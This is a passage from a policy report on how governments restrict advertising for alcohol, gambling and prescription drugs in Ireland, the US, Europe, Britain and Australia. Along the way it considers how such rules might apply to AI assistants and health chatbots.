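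Ireland relied mainly on self-regulation until it passed the Public Health (Alcohol) Act in 2018, and the act's broadcasting limits took effect about six years later. Companies cannot advertise alcohol on television between 3 a.m. and 9 p.m., or on weekday radio between 3 p.m. and 10 a.m. Cinemas may show alcohol advertisements only with films restricted to adults, and outdoor alcohol advertising is illegal within 200 metres of a school or a council playground.

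The act still allows alcohol advertising on late-evening television and on many billboards, including the boards around sports pitches. It does not mention social media, although an online safety code published in 2024 covers some video advertising. Critics call the act a "paper tiger" because inspectors have found many breaches but courts have convicted few companies.

### The American industry codes

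American law places few limits on where companies can advertise alcohol, so trade associations set most of those rules. Distillers voluntarily stayed off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Brewers and winemakers made no such promise, and beer commercials became a regular part of televised sport.

In June 1996 the distiller Seagram broke the liquor industry's voluntary ban on television advertising by running whisky ads on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The Distilled Spirits Council, the industry's trade association, ended the ban that November, arguing that it gave beer and wine an unfair advantage. Congress could not easily have replaced the ban with a law, because the Supreme Court's decision in *44 Liquormart* that May had struck down a state ban on advertising liquor prices.

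The distillers stayed off television by agreement for nearly 50 years, without the legal help that the cigarette companies had wanted in order to leave it together. The agreement collapsed within months of one large company deciding it would do better on the air. A joint promise by AI companies to avoid some kind of advertising would have the same weakness.

The beer and spirits associations' codes now allow an advertisement only where the company expects at least 73.8% of the audience to be 21 or older. The threshold was 50% until 2003, when the associations raised it to 70%. They chose the current figure to match the share of Americans aged 21 or over in the 2020 census, so it excludes only programmes whose audiences have a larger share of under-21s than the country as a whole.

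### How many under-age viewers a threshold allows

Suppose 10 million Americans watch a football match, and 73.8% of them are at least 21. The code allows a beer company to advertise during the match and reach 2.62 million people who are too young to buy beer. If a music programme has 200,000 viewers and 60% of them are under 21, the code forbids advertising there, although the advertisement would reach only 120,000 under-age viewers, less than a twentieth as many.

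Raising the threshold to 90% would lower the maximum number of under-age viewers to 1 million in an audience of 10 million. But the football match would no longer qualify, so its 7.38 million adult viewers would not see the advertisement either.

The French advertising industry's own regulator advises companies to avoid media where less than 70% of the audience is likely to be adult. The test is lenient because only about a fifth of the French population is under 18. TikTok would pass if its audience were treated as a single group. Alcohol Change UK's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a British charity's submission to a government consultation, puts under-18s at 28% of TikTok's users in June 2022, and 13-to-17-year-olds at 21% in 2024. An AI assistant with millions of teenage users could also pass if it had enough adult users.

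Online companies can instead decide user by user whether to show an advertisement. OpenAI has promised to do this in ChatGPT by showing advertisements only to adults. This is much stricter than an audience threshold if the company knows its users' ages. But if 5% of 10 million users classified as adults were really children, an advertisement shown to all 10 million would reach 500,000 children.

### Public owners of advertising space

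A public body can refuse alcohol advertisements on its own property without restricting them elsewhere. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority banned alcohol advertisements from the city's buses, subway cars and stations about eighteen months before Mayor Bill de Blasio announced a wider ban in 2019.

De Blasio's executive order banned alcohol advertising on bus shelters, newsstands, phone booths and public Wi-Fi kiosks, according to METRO Magazine's *New York City bans alcohol advertising on city property* (2019). It applied to new and renewed contracts, so existing advertisements could stay until their contracts ended. Restaurants, stadiums and concert halls that already had permission to sell alcohol on city property were exempt. The order did not cover private billboards.

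A city could similarly refuse to advertise companion chatbots on its buses. Public bodies also buy software, so a school system could buy only assistants that don't show ads to its pupils.

### Self-regulation online

Alcohol companies argue that a trade association can update its code much faster than a parliament can amend a law. In the United States, a code can also restrict truthful advertising that the First Amendment would stop the government from banning. Compliance in traditional media supports the companies' case. The FTC reported in 2014 that about 93% of the alcohol advertising placements it examined from early 2011 had met the 70% threshold. However, a company can comply fully and still reach millions of under-age viewers, as the football example shows.

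Self-regulation has a weaker record online. Mutatayi and colleagues found larger gaps in enforcement where governments had favoured self-regulation, as in Ireland, Italy and Switzerland. The French regulator's advice is also voluntary except where it repeats the law, and companies that ignore it mainly risk their reputations. In Britain, Alcohol Change UK cites a 2021 report in which more than 40% of young people had seen alcohol advertisements on social media in the past month. This does not prove that companies broke the British codes, which restrict targeting children but do not guarantee that no child will see an advertisement.

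Statutory rules are also hard to enforce on social media. Addictions France (2024) identified more than 11,300 posts promoting 802 alcohol brands, mainly on Instagram and TikTok. A later question in the Assemblée nationale cited the group's finding that 42% of the 479 influencers it observed were still publishing posts that broke the Loi Évin. In November 2026 the group said that 52% of the advertisements in its latest analysis exceeded the legal limits, according to Vinetur's *Addictions France lleva a la justicia la publicidad de alcohol en redes* (2026). Addictions France campaigns for stricter rules and sues over breaches, so its figures are not neutral estimates. They also measure only compliance with the law, so they cannot show whether French companies follow voluntary codes better or worse.

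Much of this promotion disappears before anyone can act on it. A study cited by Alcohol Change UK examined 120 popular Belgian influencers and found 2,307 references to alcohol on Instagram, 73% of them in stories, which normally vanish after a day. Some were probably unpaid, but the posts did not clearly disclose commercial partnerships, so viewers could not easily tell which. Addictions France (2025) complained that French courts often rule months after a post appears, and that suing cannot help with stories because they are already gone.

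Personalised advertisements are even harder to monitor, since only the people they target can see them. Regulators would have the same difficulty with advertisements inside an AI assistant, where each one appears in a private conversation.

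## Gambling: restoring limits after legalisation

Tobacco and alcohol companies had advertised for generations before governments restricted their advertising. Most gambling companies could not advertise until much later, because many governments had prohibited their products or kept their advertisements off television. Legalisation led to a surge in gambling advertising, and governments in Europe and Australia have since restored some limits.

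### The surge in Britain and the United States

Until September 2007, British television could carry gambling advertisements only for football pools, bingo halls and the National Lottery. The Gambling Act 2005 then let online casinos and bookmakers advertise too. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, counted 152,000 gambling advertisements on television in 2006, 537,000 in 2008 and 1.39 million in 2012. The number of times adults saw a gambling advertisement rose more slowly, from 8 billion to 30.9 billion, so many of the extra advertisements must have had small audiences.

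Companies then moved much of their marketing online, where they could target likely customers. *Online Advertising*, published by Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, cites an estimate that the industry's marketing spending rose by 56% between 2014 and 2017, to £1.5 billion.

British advertising codes forbid gambling advertisements that are likely to appeal strongly to children, but 49% of 11-to-17-year-olds still see gambling advertising on social media at least once a week (House of Lords Library, 2026). Since 2019 the industry has also voluntarily kept its commercials off television during live sport before 9 p.m. This "whistle-to-whistle" ban does not cover logos on shirts and pitch-side boards, which cameras show throughout a match, as they once showed cigarette brands. In an April 2026 debate, one MP cited the ban as a voluntary measure that had not worked (Parallel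 Parliament, 2026).

In the United States, sports betting advertising began to surge after May 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from authorising sports betting. About three-quarters of states have since legalised it. DraftKings, one of the largest betting companies, spent about $185 million on sales and marketing in 2019 and nearly $1.2 billion in 2022. Congress would find it hard to ban the advertising outright. The Supreme Court upheld limits on casino advertising in *Posadas* in 1986, but it struck down a federal ban on broadcasting such advertising in *Greater New Orleans* in 1999.

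### European bans and the Spanish ruling

Italy went furthest, with a decree of July 2018 that banned gambling advertising in all media and extended the ban to sponsorship from January 2019. The main exception was for certain national lotteries. A company that breaks the rules must pay 20% of the value of the advertising or sponsorship, with a minimum of €50,000. Betting companies have returned to football shirts by promoting news sites that share their brands. Since 2024 Inter Milan's shirts have carried the name of Betsson.sport, a sports site with the same brand as a bookmaker. Norway's alcohol law prevents the equivalent for alcohol by covering any product with the same branding.

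Spain's government issued a decree in November 2020 that confined gambling advertisements on television and radio to between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. It also banned gambling sponsorship on sports kit and in stadium names, bonuses for new customers, and the use of celebrities in advertisements, and it limited online promotion. Jdigital, an online gambling trade association, challenged the decree in court.

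In April 2024 the Spanish Supreme Court struck down the bans on welcome bonuses and celebrities, along with several of the limits on online and social media advertising. The court objected mainly that these rules restricted the freedom to run a lawful business without enough support in an act of parliament. The limits on broadcasting hours and sponsorship survived. Companies could offer welcome bonuses again, but parliament could still ban them by statute. The EU's first tobacco advertising directive had failed for a similar reason. A regulator that relied on a broadly worded statute to restrict the marketing of AI assistants could face the same objection.

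Belgium also acted by decree, and since July 2023 it has banned gambling advertisements on television and radio, in newspapers, on billboards and in most places online. The ban has covered stadiums since January 2025 and will end gambling sponsorship of professional sports clubs in 2028. It does not apply to the National Lottery, which private gambling companies regard as a competitor.

The Netherlands legalised online gambling in October 2021 and within two years banned "untargeted" advertising for it, meaning advertisements on television and radio, in print and in public places. Companies can still advertise online if at least 95% of the people they reach are 24 or older and users can opt out. This threshold is much stricter than the American beer companies' one, but the rule also pushes advertising towards personalised media, which are harder to monitor. The government banned sponsorship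 of events and television programmes in July 2024 and of sports clubs a year later.

### Australia's response to its parliamentary inquiry

An Australian parliamentary inquiry chaired by the late Peta Murphy, a Labor MP, reported in June 2023. Its most important recommendation, according to a policy brief from the Parliament of Australia, was to ban all advertising for online gambling in four phases over three years. Monash Lens' *Gambling reform* describes the phases. The first would ban online advertising, as well as radio advertising when parents drive their children to school. The second would ban broadcast advertising within an hour of live sport, the third would ban all broadcast advertising between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the fourth would ban the rest.

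The Australian Government (2026) did not respond formally until May 2026, when it "noted" all 31 recommendations without accepting or rejecting them and described a package of partial limits it had announced in April. The department in charge had compared this package with a full ban and preferred the package because it would do less damage to the businesses involved. The Office of Impact Analysis's *Wagering Advertising Reforms* (2026) graded the department's work "adequate", one step above the lowest grade, and asked for more analysis of the likely effects.

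Parliament passed a stronger version in August 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Australian Government's *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed* (2026) lists the measures. Between 5 a.m. and 8.30 p.m., companies cannot advertise betting from 15 minutes before a live sports event until 5 minutes after it. At other times between those hours, television channels can show no more than three betting advertisements an hour. The law also bans betting advertisements in sports venues and on uniforms, promotion by celebrities or influencers, and the broadcasting of promotional odds. Clubs and venues can keep existing contracts but cannot sign new ones.

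Online platforms may show betting advertisements only to people who have logged in, are over 18 and can opt out. An AI assistant would presumably count as an online platform, so it could not show betting advertisements to anyone who had not logged in. A national register called AdStop will let people opt out on every platform at once, but it has no start date yet.

*‘Mixed emotions’ on gambling reforms* (McCullough, 2026) reported that Murphy's widower, Rod Glover, saw the law as progress but thought it fell well short of what the inquiry had recommended.

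### What a bonus bet is worth

A bonus bet, which companies often call a free bet, lets a customer gamble with the company's money. The customer loses nothing if the bet loses, and usually keeps the winnings but not the stake if it wins, so the bonus is worth much less than its face value.

Suppose a bookmaker gives someone a £10 bonus bet on a match with two equally likely results. At fair odds, a winning £10 bet would return £20, including the stake, but the bookmaker keeps a 5% margin and returns £19. A winning bonus bet pays £9 because the £10 stake isn't returned. The bet wins half the time, so it is worth £4.50 on average.

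The customer would do better to bet on a long shot. If a result has a one-in-six chance and the bookmaker keeps the same margin, a winning £10 bet would ordinarily return £57. A bonus bet would return £47, which makes it worth £7.83 on average. Because the bookmaker does not return the stake on a bonus bet, customers have a reason to make riskier bets than they otherwise would.

Casino bonuses often come with a wagering requirement, which means customers must bet a multiple of the bonus before they can withdraw any winnings from it. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling promotions to be safer and simpler* (2025) gives the example of a £10 bonus that must be wagered 50 times, for a total of £500 in bets. If a slot machine keeps 4% of each stake on average, the customer would lose an average of £20 on those bets, twice the value of the bonus.

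More generally, a bonus of *B* pounds is worth *B*(1 − *mw*) on average, where *m* is the share of each stake that the game keeps and *w* is the wagering multiple. The table applies this to a £10 bonus on a game that keeps 4%.

| Wagering requirement | Total the customer must stake | Average loss while playing | Average result, including the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | £100 | £4 | £6 gain |
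| 25 times | £250 | £10 | £0 |
| 50 times | £500 | £20 | £10 loss |
| 60 times | £600 | £24 | £14 loss |

These averages assume that customers use their own money to meet the requirement if the bonus runs out, and stop as soon as they have met it. Someone who plays only with the bonus cannot lose more than the bonus, but will often run out before meeting the requirement.

A gambling company can profit even from a bonus with good terms if enough customers keep gambling afterwards. A free month of an AI subscription, or a companion chatbot's reward for returning every day, can build a habit in much the same way, although the user does not have to gamble to benefit.

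### Limits on offers and messages

Since 19 January 2026, British gambling companies have not been allowed to set a wagering requirement above ten times the bonus. Some had required up to 60 times, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Gambling Commission introduces ban on mixed product promotional offers*. The Gambling Commission considered banning wagering requirements altogether, but thought this would hurt smaller companies, which cannot afford as many generous offers as their largest competitors. The cap removes the worst terms, but it also makes bonuses more attractive, as the first row of the table shows.

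The Commission also banned offers that require two kinds of gambling, such as a sports bet that earns free spins on a slot machine, because people who gamble on several products are at greater risk of harm. Since May 2025, companies have also needed a customer's consent to send marketing messages for each product and channel, according to SBC News (2025). For example, a customer's consent to emails about football betting does not cover texts about casino games.

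Australia's new law will ban gambling companies from sending inducements directly to customers in the first 14 days after they sign up, or for three months after they leave BetStop, the national self-exclusion register for betting. Companies will also have to stop sending inducements to any customer who appears to be at risk of harm. Senet Group's *Australia's gambling advertising reforms* (2026) lists signs that companies must consider, such as rising spending, repeated deposits in one session, failed deposits and betting at unusual hours. Staff and marketing partners will no longer be able to earn commission based on how much a customer gambles. The government has not yet set a start date for the limits on inducements.

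Betting companies already use this kind of data to decide whom to reward. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) describes how DraftKings gave VIP status to a reporter from the investigative newsroom ProPublica who had deliberately bet like a problem gambler. Ohio's regulators have since proposed limits on advertising to people who have turned on an app's responsible-gambling tools. Senator Richard Blumenthal has asked several companies, including prediction markets (where people trade on the outcome of events), about their VIP schemes (SBC Americas, *Blumenthal steps up VIP probe by quizzing leading sportsbooks, prediction markets*, 2026).

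An AI company can also see who uses its product for hours or late at night. A legislature could copy the Australian rule and make the company stop sending these users messages that encourage them to return. But it would first need evidence about which patterns of use indicate harm, since someone who talks to an assistant at 3 a.m. may be working late.

Blumenthal is also the Senate sponsor of the SAFE Bet Act, which would require states that allow sports betting to meet federal minimum standards. It would ban betting advertisements during live sport and between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., prohibit promotions such as bonus bets, and limit customers to five deposits a day. Companies could not use AI to track individual customers' habits or write personalised offers. *I'm Fighting to Hold Betting Companies Accountable* (Tonko, 2026), a letter to constituents from the House sponsor, quotes a former DraftKings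 analyst on the company's approach: "If you lose more, we give you more, so you keep playing more." Paul Tonko reintroduced the bill in 2025, and it was still a proposal in October 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Gambling sponsors in English football

In 2023 Premier League clubs agreed to remove gambling brands from the front of their match shirts, starting with the 2026–27 season. The agreement did not cover sleeves or pitch-side boards. *Premier League clubs face sponsorship hit from gambling clampdown* (Brown, 2026) reports that some brands have moved to those spaces and others to training kit.

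Many of these sponsors have no British licence. They can legally sponsor a club if they block people in Britain from using their websites, and they pay to reach the league's viewers abroad. But British fans can bypass the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location. Brown reported that the number of clubs with unlicensed partners rose from six during the summer to ten by early September. Entain, a licensed company with an obvious interest in the matter, soon counted 11 of the 20 clubs (Tupikova, 2026, *11 of 20 Premier League Clubs Now Carry an Unlicensed Gambling Sponsor*).

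The government has proposed making sponsorship deals with unlicensed gambling companies a crime and is preparing legislation for 2027. Evans (2026) noted in *DCMS extends unlicensed gambling sponsorship ban to include non-sport deals* that the ban would also cover deals outside sport, but probably not "white-label" deals, in which a licensed company runs a British website under another company's brand.

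The UK government does not plan to go much further. In September, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) recommended a comprehensive advertising ban as soon as practicable, with some exemptions. The government rejected the ban in November, along with most of the committee's proposals on sport and online advertising (Tupikova, *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*, 2026).

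### Whether bans help unlicensed companies

Licensed companies argue that advertising limits punish businesses that obey the law. Britain's Betting and Gaming Council, their trade association, says many people cannot tell whether an advertisement comes from a licensed company. If legal companies became less visible while illegal ones continued to advertise, more customers might end up on illegal sites. Those customers would be worse off, because illegal operators can ignore self-exclusion registers and age checks.

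Dutch estimates give this argument some support. The Dutch regulator estimated that only about half of the money people lost online in late 2024 went to licensed companies, even though roughly nine in ten players used only legal sites. The people who gambled illegally were losing far more than average. But the Netherlands had also tightened its deposit limits that October, and heavy gamblers have a good reason to avoid them whatever advertisements they see, so the estimates cannot show how much of the problem came from the advertising ban.

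Australia's experience suggests that advertising by licensed companies does not stop illegal gambling from growing. The government reported in May 2026 that the illegal offshore market was growing faster than the licensed one, and expected it to reach A$5 billion by 2029. Licensed companies could still advertise heavily during this growth. The illegal market might have grown even faster without their advertisements, but nobody has shown that.

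Governments can also act against illegal companies directly. Australia has blocked more than 1,500 illegal gambling websites, and its new law lets banks stop payments to them. A comprehensive ban might make illegal advertisements easier for platforms to find, because they would not have to check whether each advertiser had a licence.

The argument is harder to apply to AI assistants, since most countries do not license them. The closest equivalent to an illegal casino might be a foreign companion app that ignores local marketing rules. Assistants can also lead people to illegal gambling without showing advertisements, by recommending a site in an answer. The British government has said its illegal gambling taskforce could look at chatbots that promote such sites to children.

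## Prescription drugs: controlling what an advertisement may claim

Prescription drugs do a great deal of good as well as harm, so advertising them may help people. Someone who has had migraines for years might learn that a treatment exists, or might press a doctor for a drug that is wrong for them. American law lets companies advertise these drugs to the public but closely controls what the advertisements may claim. AI assistants also help many people and harm some, which makes drugs a better comparison than cigarettes. Unlike chatbots, however, prescription drugs require a doctor's approval.

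### What an American drug advertisement must contain

In 1962 Congress transferred authority over prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA. The same law made companies prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. It also required advertisements to include a true statement of the drug's effectiveness, side effects and contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take it). The FDA issued its first detailed rules in 1963, according to its *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023).

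The current rules, FDA's *Prescription Drug Advertising*, let companies advertise a drug only for uses the agency has approved. If a drug is approved for epilepsy, the manufacturer can advertise it only for epilepsy, even if many doctors also prescribe it for migraine. A company cannot promote a drug as safe or effective before the FDA approves it. In August 2026 the FDA accused Alar Pharmaceuticals of making misleading claims about an experimental ketamine drug for depression, according to RAPS's *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug*.

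Advertisements must also show "fair balance" between benefits and risks. The information about risks must be comparable in depth and detail to the claims about benefits, though the FDA does not require equal time for each. A commercial would fail if it spent forty seconds showing a patient who can garden again and then said only that side effects may occur. The requirement applies to every part of the advertisement, so a company cannot correct a misleading headline with an accurate paragraph further down. A company also cannot call its drug safer than a competitor's without substantial evidence.

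A drug company that mentions a benefit in an advertisement must also disclose the risks, even if omitting them would not mislead anyone, so this duty is stricter than the FTC's ban on deception.

In print, the company must add a "brief summary", which covers every side effect and contraindication in the approved labelling that is relevant to the advertised use. This summary often fills several pages. On television and radio, the company must include a "major statement" of the most important risks. It must also either present the brief summary or make "adequate provision" for the audience to get the full labelling some other way.

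An advertisement that names a drug without saying what it treats is exempt from these disclosures, because it makes no claim that they would need to balance. Companies cannot use such "reminder" advertisements for drugs that carry the FDA's most serious warning, except to give prices.

### How television advertising became practical

Drug companies began advertising to the public in the early 1980s, and in 1985 the FDA confirmed that its existing rules applied. Those rules suited medical journals, where a company could print the brief summary of a drug's risks in small type on the next page, but not television. If a brief summary were 1,500 words long and an announcer read 150 words a minute, a one-minute commercial would need another ten minutes for the risks.

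Companies tried to work around the problem. In July 1997 Pharmacia & Upjohn launched a two-minute commercial for its contraceptive Depo-Provera that was almost half text, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Rx Ads Reach Couch Potatoes*. Others ran reminder advertisements, which confused viewers because they never learned what the drug was for.

The FDA discussed the difficulty at a public hearing in 1995. In 1997 it issued draft guidance on how a commercial could make adequate provision. The company could state the major risks on air and refer viewers to a free telephone number, a website, a print advertisement and their doctor for the rest. The final version, issued in August 1999, changed little, as the FDA's *Consumer-Directed Broadcast Advertisements Guidance Questions and Answers* (1999) explains.

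An ordinary commercial could now name both a drug and the disease it treated. In 2007 companies spent $4.77 billion advertising prescription drugs to the public, including $2.87 billion (60%) on television. In 2020 they spent $6.58 billion, 70% of it on television.

The guidance removed the main obstacle to commercials, and companies had good reasons to run them. Patients cannot prescribe drugs for themselves, but they decide whether to see a doctor, whether to ask about a particular drug and whether to keep taking it. A company that holds a drug's patent collects most of the extra sales from advertising it, while the maker of a generic drug would also be paying to promote its competitors' identical pills. Commercials therefore tend to promote newer and more expensive drugs.

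### The 2023 clarity rule

In 2007 Congress required companies to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". The FDA proposed standards for this in 2010 but did not finish them until November 2023. It blamed much of the delay on emergencies such as Ebola and COVID-19, which had taken up its staff. Companies had until 20 November 2024 to comply.

The major statement must now be in plain language, and the announcer must speak at least as clearly as in the rest of the commercial. On television, the main risks must appear as readable text while the announcer describes them. During the statement, companies also cannot use sounds or images that are likely to interfere with viewers' understanding of it. The rule did not change which risks companies must mention.

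The FDA ran an experiment on some of these points while it was writing the rule. It varied whether the risks appeared as text, how cheerful the images were, and whether the images contradicted the announcer. Viewers understood the risks better when they could read them as well as hear them, but the FDA found no sign that cheerful or contradictory images reduced understanding. The experiment therefore supports the text requirement much better than the limit on distracting images, for which the FDA relied on other research.

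The FDA estimated that the rule would cost companies about $31 million a year, roughly 0.5% of what they spent on advertising to the public in 2020. A similar rule would be easy to apply to a voice assistant that read out paid advertisements. The assistant would have to state the risks at the same speed and volume as the benefits.

### The September 2025 crackdown

On 9 September 2025 President Trump directed the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to increase the amount of risk information in prescription drug advertisements as far as the law allowed, and directed the FDA to enforce its existing rules (*Memorandum on Addressing Misleading Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements*, 2025). Kennedy had previously called for a ban on television drug advertising, but when reporters asked about a complete ban, an official said the administration planned no further steps, according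 to Good Morning America (2025).

The same day, the FDA announced that it was sending thousands of letters telling companies to remove misleading advertisements, and about 100 cease-and-desist letters over particular ones. A week later it had published 75 of the letters (Levy and Wicks, 2025, *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*). Thirty-five were warning letters, which threaten legal action, and 40 were milder "untitled" letters. In several, the FDA objected to montages of patients enjoying life. Unlike the French alcohol law, the FDA's rules do not ban such scenes outright, so the agency can object to them only if they mislead, for example by exaggerating what a drug does.

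Enforcement had almost stopped before the crackdown. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, counted more than 130 enforcement letters a year in the late 1990s and three in 2023. Companies had not become noticeably more careful. The FDA cited a 2024 review of drug promotion on social media in which every post by a drug company mentioned benefits but only a third mentioned possible harms.

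The agency has continued to send letters since then, and by July 2026 it was on course to send more than 50 that year, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026). Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* reports that many recent letters concern the overall impression an advertisement leaves on consumers, so a company cannot rely on having included all the required words.

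HHS also plans to extend its oversight of online drug promotion to "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions". It has not explained how fair balance would work in a conversation. If a patient asked a drug company's chatbot only about benefits, the company would presumably have to make it mention the risks too.

### The plan to end "adequate provision"

As part of the September 2025 crackdown, the FDA announced that it would write a rule to stop companies from sending viewers elsewhere for the full list of risks. Every commercial that made a claim about a drug would have to contain the brief summary. In July 2026 the agency added the rule to the government's agenda of planned regulations, with a proposal due in December 2026, followed by two or three months for public comment. The plan was still at an early stage in mid-November, according to *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes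 Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026), which criticises it. Companies can therefore still follow the 1997 guidance.

Adequate provision has been in the FDA's regulations since 1969, and the 1997 guidance explained how to satisfy it. HHS is therefore only partly right when it calls the provision a "loophole" from 1997 that lets companies hide safety information, and says the new rule would simply restore the earlier position. Commercials must already state the major risks, but HHS is right that drug commercials were rare before the guidance.

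The rule would probably make television drug advertisements rare again. In its agenda entry, the FDA anticipates "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". Jason Cober, who worked for 18 years in the FDA office that reviews drug promotion, says in *Experts* (Eglovitch, 2026) that a company might manage to fit in the summary if its drug had very few risks. The rule could therefore keep advertisements for the safest drugs on television and remove the rest, though imperfectly, because a drug can have many minor side effects without being especially dangerous.

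Viewers would probably not learn more. Levy and Wasserstein (2026) point out in *Coming Soon* that the FDA once advised companies to give consumers the most important risks in print instead of an exhaustive list. If readers struggle with a long list they can study at their own pace, viewers are unlikely to do better with one read aloud. Cober also cited a 2018 study by FDA staff that found that telling viewers where to find more information did not impair their understanding of a drug's risks and benefits.

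Lawyers expect the industry to challenge the rule under the First Amendment, which has protected truthful advertising of drug prices since the Supreme Court's *Virginia Pharmacy* decision in 1976. Some critics of the industry want to go further than the FDA. In July 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the agency to ban all advertising of prescription drugs to the public, arguing that neither better rules nor stricter enforcement could prevent the harm.

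A disclosure requirement can amount to a ban if the disclosure costs more than the advertisement is worth. The same could happen to AI companies if a legislature made them list every known way an assistant can fail. The list would fit on a web page, but not in a 30-second commercial.

### Europe and New Zealand

In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC bans companies from advertising prescription drugs to the public. Companies may still advertise these drugs to doctors, and they may advertise most non-prescription medicines to everyone. National authorities can also approve public vaccination campaigns by manufacturers.

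The directive distinguishes advertising from information. A company may answer a specific question about one of its drugs, or discuss a disease as long as it does not refer, even indirectly, to a treatment. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that a manufacturer could put a drug's approved leaflet on a website for people who went looking for it, but could not select or rewrite the information to promote the drug.

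AI assistants rewrite nearly everything, although usually for the user and not a drug company. But the same court held in 2009 that a message can count as drug advertising even if its author is independent of the manufacturer, so an assistant's enthusiastic recommendation of a prescription drug could conceivably qualify, even if nobody had paid for it.

New Zealand and the United States both restrict the advertising of prescription drugs to the public, although Public Citizen calls them the only developed countries that allow "unfettered" advertising. New Zealand's Medicines Act prohibits misleading advertisements, and the advertising industry runs a service that checks medicine advertisements before they appear. In the United States, the FDA generally sees an advertisement only when the company starts using it, and Congress has barred the agency from routinely requiring advance approval.

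The European ban assumes that patients can learn about treatments from their doctors. Nobody has a comparable duty to tell people which AI assistant would suit them, so a similar ban on advertising assistants would keep more information from the public than the drug ban does.

### How a claim can turn a product into a drug or device

A seller can bring an ordinary product under medical regulation by making a medical claim for it. American law treats a product as a drug or medical device if its seller intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA infers this "intended use" from labels, advertisements and other evidence, such as how the product works. In 2009 it warned General Mills that the company was promoting Cheerios, a breakfast cereal, as an unapproved drug by claiming on the packet that eating it could lower cholesterol by 4% in six weeks.

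European law on medical devices works in much the same way. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flat wooden stick, which is a food accessory when a company sells it for ice lollies but a medical device when a company sells an identical one for holding down a patient's tongue.

The same reasoning applies to software. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the European device rules because their makers do not give them a medical purpose. Many specialised health chatbots look harder to exempt. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a September 2024 survey of 1,055 such chatbots, which found that none had approval from European, American or Australian medical regulators, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts, for example by using "Doctor" or "Therapist" in their name.

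### A journal that becomes a treatment

Suppose a company sells a chatbot called Daybook, which asks users about their day, saves their answers and suggests something to think about tomorrow. The company first advertises it as "a private journal that asks better questions". In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease, so Daybook would not need the FDA's permission. The company would still have to obey the general law on deception, so it could not advertise the journal as private unless it was.

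Sales are disappointing, so the company changes the slogan to "Daybook treats depression" without changing the software. Because the company has now announced that it intends Daybook to treat a disease, the FDA would probably regard it as a medical device. The company would then need to meet the agency's requirements before selling Daybook for that purpose.

| Slogan | Likely position in the United States | Likely position in the EU |
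|---|---|---|
| "A private journal that asks better questions" | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |
| "Unwind after a stressful day" | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |
| "Helps people with depression keep a routine" | Unclear, because it mentions a disease but does not promise to treat it | Unclear, for the same reason |
| "Treats depression" | Medical device | Medical device, probably in Class IIa or higher |

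Class IIa is the second of Europe's four risk classes. The company would need clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by an independent body. Regulators might choose a higher class, since bad advice to a suicidal user could be fatal. Any chatbot in Class IIa or above also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds requirements such as human oversight.

The new slogan could be illegal even if it were true. Under the law on deception, the company could defend the claim with substantiation, or evidence it already held, such as a good clinical trial. Under the law on medical devices, the company would have to satisfy the regulator before using the slogan. This control is much stronger than checking claims after they appear, and it does not require the government to ban any advertisement for an approved product.

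The fair balance rule covers prescription drugs, not devices, so it would not automatically apply to Daybook. If the FDA classed Daybook as a "restricted" device, a separate law would require its advertisements to state the product's uses and main risks. Otherwise, the FTC would police the advertisements under its ordinary rules.

The company might instead keep the journal slogan while Daybook told unhappy users it could treat their depression. A regulator could use those messages as evidence of intended use, especially if the company had written them. If Daybook had generated them on its own, the company could reply that it never intended the claim. The company's design choices would matter too. Marsfeldt and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that gives general health information will probably fall outside the European rules, but one that tailors its advice to a particular patient may not.

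Regulation based on intended use is less effective against a company that makes no medical claims. Millions of people could discuss their depression with a general assistant while its maker advertised it only for writing emails and planning holidays. The maker would benefit from the medical use without having to show that the assistant helped. A rule about claims can stop the company from promising treatment, as rules in some American states now do for AI therapy, but it does not make the conversations safer.

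## Warnings that sellers must carry

A warning rule makes a company say something it would rather leave out, while a rule about claims stops it from saying something, such as that its journal app treats depression. Under a warning rule, the company can still advertise and buyers get more information, so American courts often accept a warning where they would reject a ban. But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people repeat its messages, so courts can strike down warnings too.

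### The Zauderer standard

In the early 1980s Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients among women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement included a drawing of the device and said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined Zauderer for the drawing, for the legal advice in the advertisement and for leaving out the costs. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985) that the state could not ban an accurate drawing or truthful advice, but could require a lawyer to mention the costs.

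The Court reasoned that a seller has very little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its own service. A state may therefore require a disclosure that is reasonably related to preventing deception, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. This standard is much easier for a state to meet than the Central Hudson test, which courts use for most limits on commercial speech. In a 2014 case about country-of-origin labels on meat, the D.C. Circuit extended the Zauderer standard to disclosures with purposes other than preventing deception.

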